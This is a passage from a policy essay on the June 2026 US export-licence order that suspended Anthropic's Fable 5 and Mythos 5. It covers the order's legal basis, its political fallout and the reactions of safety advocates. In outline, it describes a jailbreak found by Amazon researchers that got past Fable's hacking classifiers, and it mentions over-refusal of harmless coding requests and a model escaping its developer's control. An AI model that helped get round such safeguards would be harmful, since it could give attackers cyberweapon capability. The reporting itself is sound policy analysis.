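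The government has one way to make laboratories pay for security without regulating the whole industry. Kraus notes that the 2025 defence act requires the Pentagon to develop cyber and physical security standards for the AI it adopts, and to write them into the relevant contracts. A laboratory that finds the standards too expensive can give up the Pentagon's business, which would leave its weights no safer than before.

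## The June 2026 licence order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, sent Anthropic an is-informed letter under export law, requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. General access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

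Many safety advocates had long wanted a government to be able to stop the release of a dangerous model. In June 2026 the American government did something close to that, but it published no criteria and used a law written to control exports.

### From Mythos to the letter

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced its first Mythos model, which could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into a working attack. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release. It offered Mythos first to 12 American technology and financial companies, which could use it to repair their own systems, and then to about 40 more. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration later approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, but Anthropic added about 50 others, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A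 person close to Anthropic said the company cut off access quickly when the government asked. News reports named SK Telecom, which denied any link to China.

The episode damaged trust. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out, so worry about China was part of the background, but the reported trigger had nothing to do with China.

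Fable 5, released on 9 June, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with much stronger safeguards. The safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block hacking-related requests. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets around the safeguards, and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the threat to banks. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's.

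The next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and both models were offline by 10 pm.

The two sides give different accounts of that Friday. David Sacks, by then only an informal adviser to the administration, wrote that the jailbreak gave Fable the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said the company had claimed that Dario Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A person close to Anthropic replied that there was no retreat, that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that they never refused to fix anything.

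Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) played down the jailbreak, saying it amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, and had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. The company's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the one working exploit in Amazon's report.

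Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it had a great deal to lose. The tests also address only part of the government's concern. Fable's safeguards were supposed to block this kind of request, and someone who gets past them once may do so again with a more harmful one. Anthropic replies that it had set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that Amazon's technique only got through requests within that margin. This conflicts with a Fox Business report that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the model's full hacking abilities.

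In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, was responsible for such assessments. But Anthropic says researchers from that centre tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the 90-minute deadline is harder to explain, though the researchers may have reached that view only after the letter went out.

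### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks stalled two days later. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The restriction on Fable stayed in place until 30 June.

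Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also refused more harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its strongest models, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for their research. It also began drafting a scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. No agreed scale existed before, so officials had no common standard for deciding whether Amazon's discovery was an emergency.

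The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). OpenAI agreed, so the government did not need to send it a letter.

### When using a model counts as an export

Earlier controls had covered shipping chips and, on paper, transferring model weights under the Diffusion Rule. A customer who uses Fable over the internet receives neither, because the model runs on a company's servers and the customer gets only its answers. BIS's old view that renting out computers was not an export also covered software used remotely, if no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the three opinions behind this view were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

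The letter relied on two powers. One, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that Mythos's reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but it found no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to restrict foreigners everywhere.

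Suppose a Canadian engineer lives in San Francisco on a work visa and works for an American bank. She asks Fable to check the bank's payment software for flaws. The server is in Oregon, so neither her question nor the answer leaves the United States.

Export law can still apply, because showing the engineer controlled technology would count as a "deemed export" to her home country. If the bank gave her blueprints for a controlled machine, the law would treat that as sending them to Canada. A colleague with a green card could see the blueprints freely, because the rule does not treat permanent residents as foreign.

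Whether the engineer needs a licence for Fable depends on what the government is controlling, and Rozenshtein distinguishes three possibilities. If the government controls only the weights, she can use the model without a licence because she never receives them, though a Canadian who handled the weights at Anthropic would need one. If it controls dangerous answers, whether she needs a licence depends on what she asks. A list of unknown flaws in widely used payment software might count as technology for a cyberattack, but advice on formatting a spreadsheet would not. If it controls any access to the running model, she needs a licence before using it for anything, including the spreadsheet.

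Lutnick's letter took the last and broadest approach, covering all foreign persons, including the engineer from a close ally. The far more lenient Diffusion Rule had let American laboratories share even model weights with Chinese employees. The engineer's American manager could legally have kept using Fable, but only if Anthropic had been able to tell the two users apart.

Lawyers disagreed about whether the order would survive in court. Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter's legal grounds were public, found the authority plausible on its face but doubted that remote use was an export. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". He thought it stretched powers that Congress had never designed for public AI services, and might also raise free speech problems, because courts have protected published computer code.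 The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, also weakened the government's case, because Congress would hardly need to give BIS power over remote use if BIS already had it. By the end of June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order.

### Hawks and the administration

Chris McGuire, who helped design the 2022 chip controls, sympathised with the order's aim but criticised how the government pursued it. In *Emergency Pod*, a ChinaTalk interview (Schneider, 2026), he credited the administration with recognising that very powerful models need regulation. But he called its approach ad hoc and wanted companies to know in advance what was allowed. He also thought it absurd that Canadians could not use the models while loopholes let the chips used to make them go to China. He said Biden officials had generally exempted emerging technologies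 from the deemed export rule because of its effect on American business.

McGuire then used the episode to argue for chip controls. He said that good domestic rules take a long time to write, and that a badly designed one can slow American companies down. A country has time to deliberate and room to make mistakes if it is far ahead of China, but has to improvise if its lead is small. Amodei made a similar argument after Davos, that a lead over China gives democracies time to be careful. McGuire also wants to hold China back as an end in itself, so in his case the competition and safety arguments support each other.

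Members of Congress who worry about China complained instead about BIS's inaction. At the July hearing, Bill Huizenga, who leads the Chip Security Act in the House, asked Kessler why BIS had not acted on an October 2025 letter from four committee chairmen about high-risk sectors such as chipmaking equipment and undersea cables. S&P Global reports that BIS had added no names to its export blacklist since that month, the longest gap since 2008. Hawks could reasonably ask why BIS had added no Chinese companies in that time when it had restricted Anthropic within a day.

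Supporters of the order inside the administration were not obvious allies of AI safety. In October 2025 Sacks had accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to win regulation that suited it. His defence of the order is also hard to reconcile with his wish for the world to run on American technology. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) notes that President Trump had created a programme in 2025 to sell allies complete packages of American AI, including models. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. His reaction gave critics a reason to suspect that hostility to Anthropic caused the order, though it does not show that it did.

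### Safety advocates and the missing criteria

Anthropic itself had asked for a power of this kind. Earlier in June, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessments found unacceptable risks, with safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. After the shutdown, the company repeated its support for such a power, but said it should be used through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

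Most of the safety advocates who commented took a similar position, though they differed over how far to trust the government. Adam Gleave, who runs the research group FAR.AI, told Axios (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, 2026) that things felt "very ad hoc" and that people are only as safe as the least safe model on the market. His second point is more damaging to the order, because removing Fable achieves little if, as Anthropic claimed, an attacker can get the same help from a competitor's model.

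Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, came closest to welcoming the precedent. He compared regulation to refereeing, which nobody leaves to the players, and wanted the government, despite its present limitations, to have authority over AI. Helen Toner preferred that neither the government nor the companies have full control, and called for an agency with enough technical skill to question companies about what they build and how they test it.

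Toner also doubted that release was the right moment to intervene. Companies are in a hurry to launch, so any check at that point will probably be rushed. A model can also do harm before release, if staff misuse it or someone steals it. She suggested assessing the strongest models inside each company regularly, perhaps every three months. Lutnick's order instead limited who could use two finished models and left Anthropic free to train a stronger one.

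*Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion article in Transformer, was much angrier. Its author, who claimed to have backed every serious attempt to make AI oversight reviewable, called the shutdown reckless. Ten days before the letter, the White House had chosen a voluntary system for reviewing new models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. The article also argued that the models could make people safer because defenders use them to find and fix flaws.

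Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts made the same point in an open letter to the administration, which Bracy describes in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. They warned that Chinese open models were only months behind, so taking the best tools away from American defenders was dangerous. The signatories were using the same gap that hawks cite for denying chips to China to argue against restricting an American model.

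The order could also discourage companies from being candid about risk. Anthropic had publicised Mythos's hacking abilities, limited its release and put up with complaints that Fable refused too many requests. A quieter company might have attracted less attention. If officials act on whatever danger they happen to hear about, developers have a reason to disclose less, and safety advocates would lose information they depend on.

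Kessler confirmed to Congress that the order had skipped the interagency review that ordinary licence applications go through, and said that an is-informed letter did not need one. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies.

### Allies and trade specialists

Foreign politicians saw the shutdown mainly as a sign of how much their countries depended on the United States. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister who is running for president, said that a country relying on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that British researchers, companies and hospitals had been using the model. Neither was speaking for his government. The British government's AI Security Institute had worked with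 Anthropic to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and under the letter its British staff would have needed a licence to use the model.

The European Commission had already proposed measures earlier that month to build up European chips, cloud services and AI, but the order gave supporters of independence an unusually good example to cite. An article from CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs, said doubts about American reliability were justified. Those doubts also matter for chip policy, because Washington wants the Dutch and Japanese governments to copy its controls on chipmaking tools and expects partner countries to buy American AI instead of Chinese.

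William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, treats the case as the latest version of an old problem in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. He recalls that strict American limits on night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption encouraged buyers to find other suppliers and other countries to develop their own versions. He thinks hawks underestimate this effect, and that those who want to sell American technology everywhere underestimate how much of it will end up in China or Russia. His only remedy is to innovate faster, which would not reassure anyone who thinks AI is already moving too fast. Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing for Lawfare, argue that export controls cannot stop advanced AI from spreading, but that the United States could regulate AI at home without stifling competition.

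### The earlier fight with the Pentagon

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon when the letter arrived. The Pentagon had wanted a contract that let it use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Officials objected that these limits were too strict, although in June they objected that Anthropic restricted its models too little. Herrera and Nolan report that when the two sides could not agree on the contract, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had never before applied to an American business. This barred the armed forces from using Anthropic's models, and defence contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the label in court, but an appeals court upheld it in September 2026.

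### An alliance with an American target

The officials who acted in June were more worried about attacks on American banks and infrastructure than about competition with China, which alone would have given them no reason to hold back a leading American model. Their fear overlaps with both the hawks' case and the safety case, but the two groups did not unite behind the order. McGuire and Toner, who come from different sides of the chip alliance, both wanted the government to have a say over powerful models but disliked improvised decisions.

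China hawks and safety advocates might find it harder to agree on a replacement. Export law can keep a model from foreigners, which is often what a hawk wants. If Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality, Americans would have kept access to Fable, including any American criminal who knew the jailbreak. Safety advocates see this as a serious gap, because a cyberattack from inside the United States can do as much damage as one from abroad, and a model that escapes its developer's control may do harm without a foreign user.

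An American company is also much better placed to resist restrictions than a Chinese buyer. Anthropic could send its engineers to Washington, call on American customers who had lost a product, and promise specific changes in return for relief. It had its models back in less than three weeks. Chinese companies, which have no representation in Congress, have faced limits on the best Nvidia chips for four years. Hawks and safety advocates who want lasting limits on an American developer will probably face stronger opposition than they did over sales to China.

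Even so, the government kept some of the power it had claimed. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the order as effectively a licensing regime that could extend to other laboratories. Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman from California, asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary system for reviewing new models.

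Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could make that threat more predictable by publishing a control based on technical measures of a model's abilities. Writing such a control would force hawks and safety advocates to say what they want from it. A hawk could be satisfied with a list of models that foreigners may not use, while a safety advocate would want to know which models a company may release to anyone and which it should not build yet.
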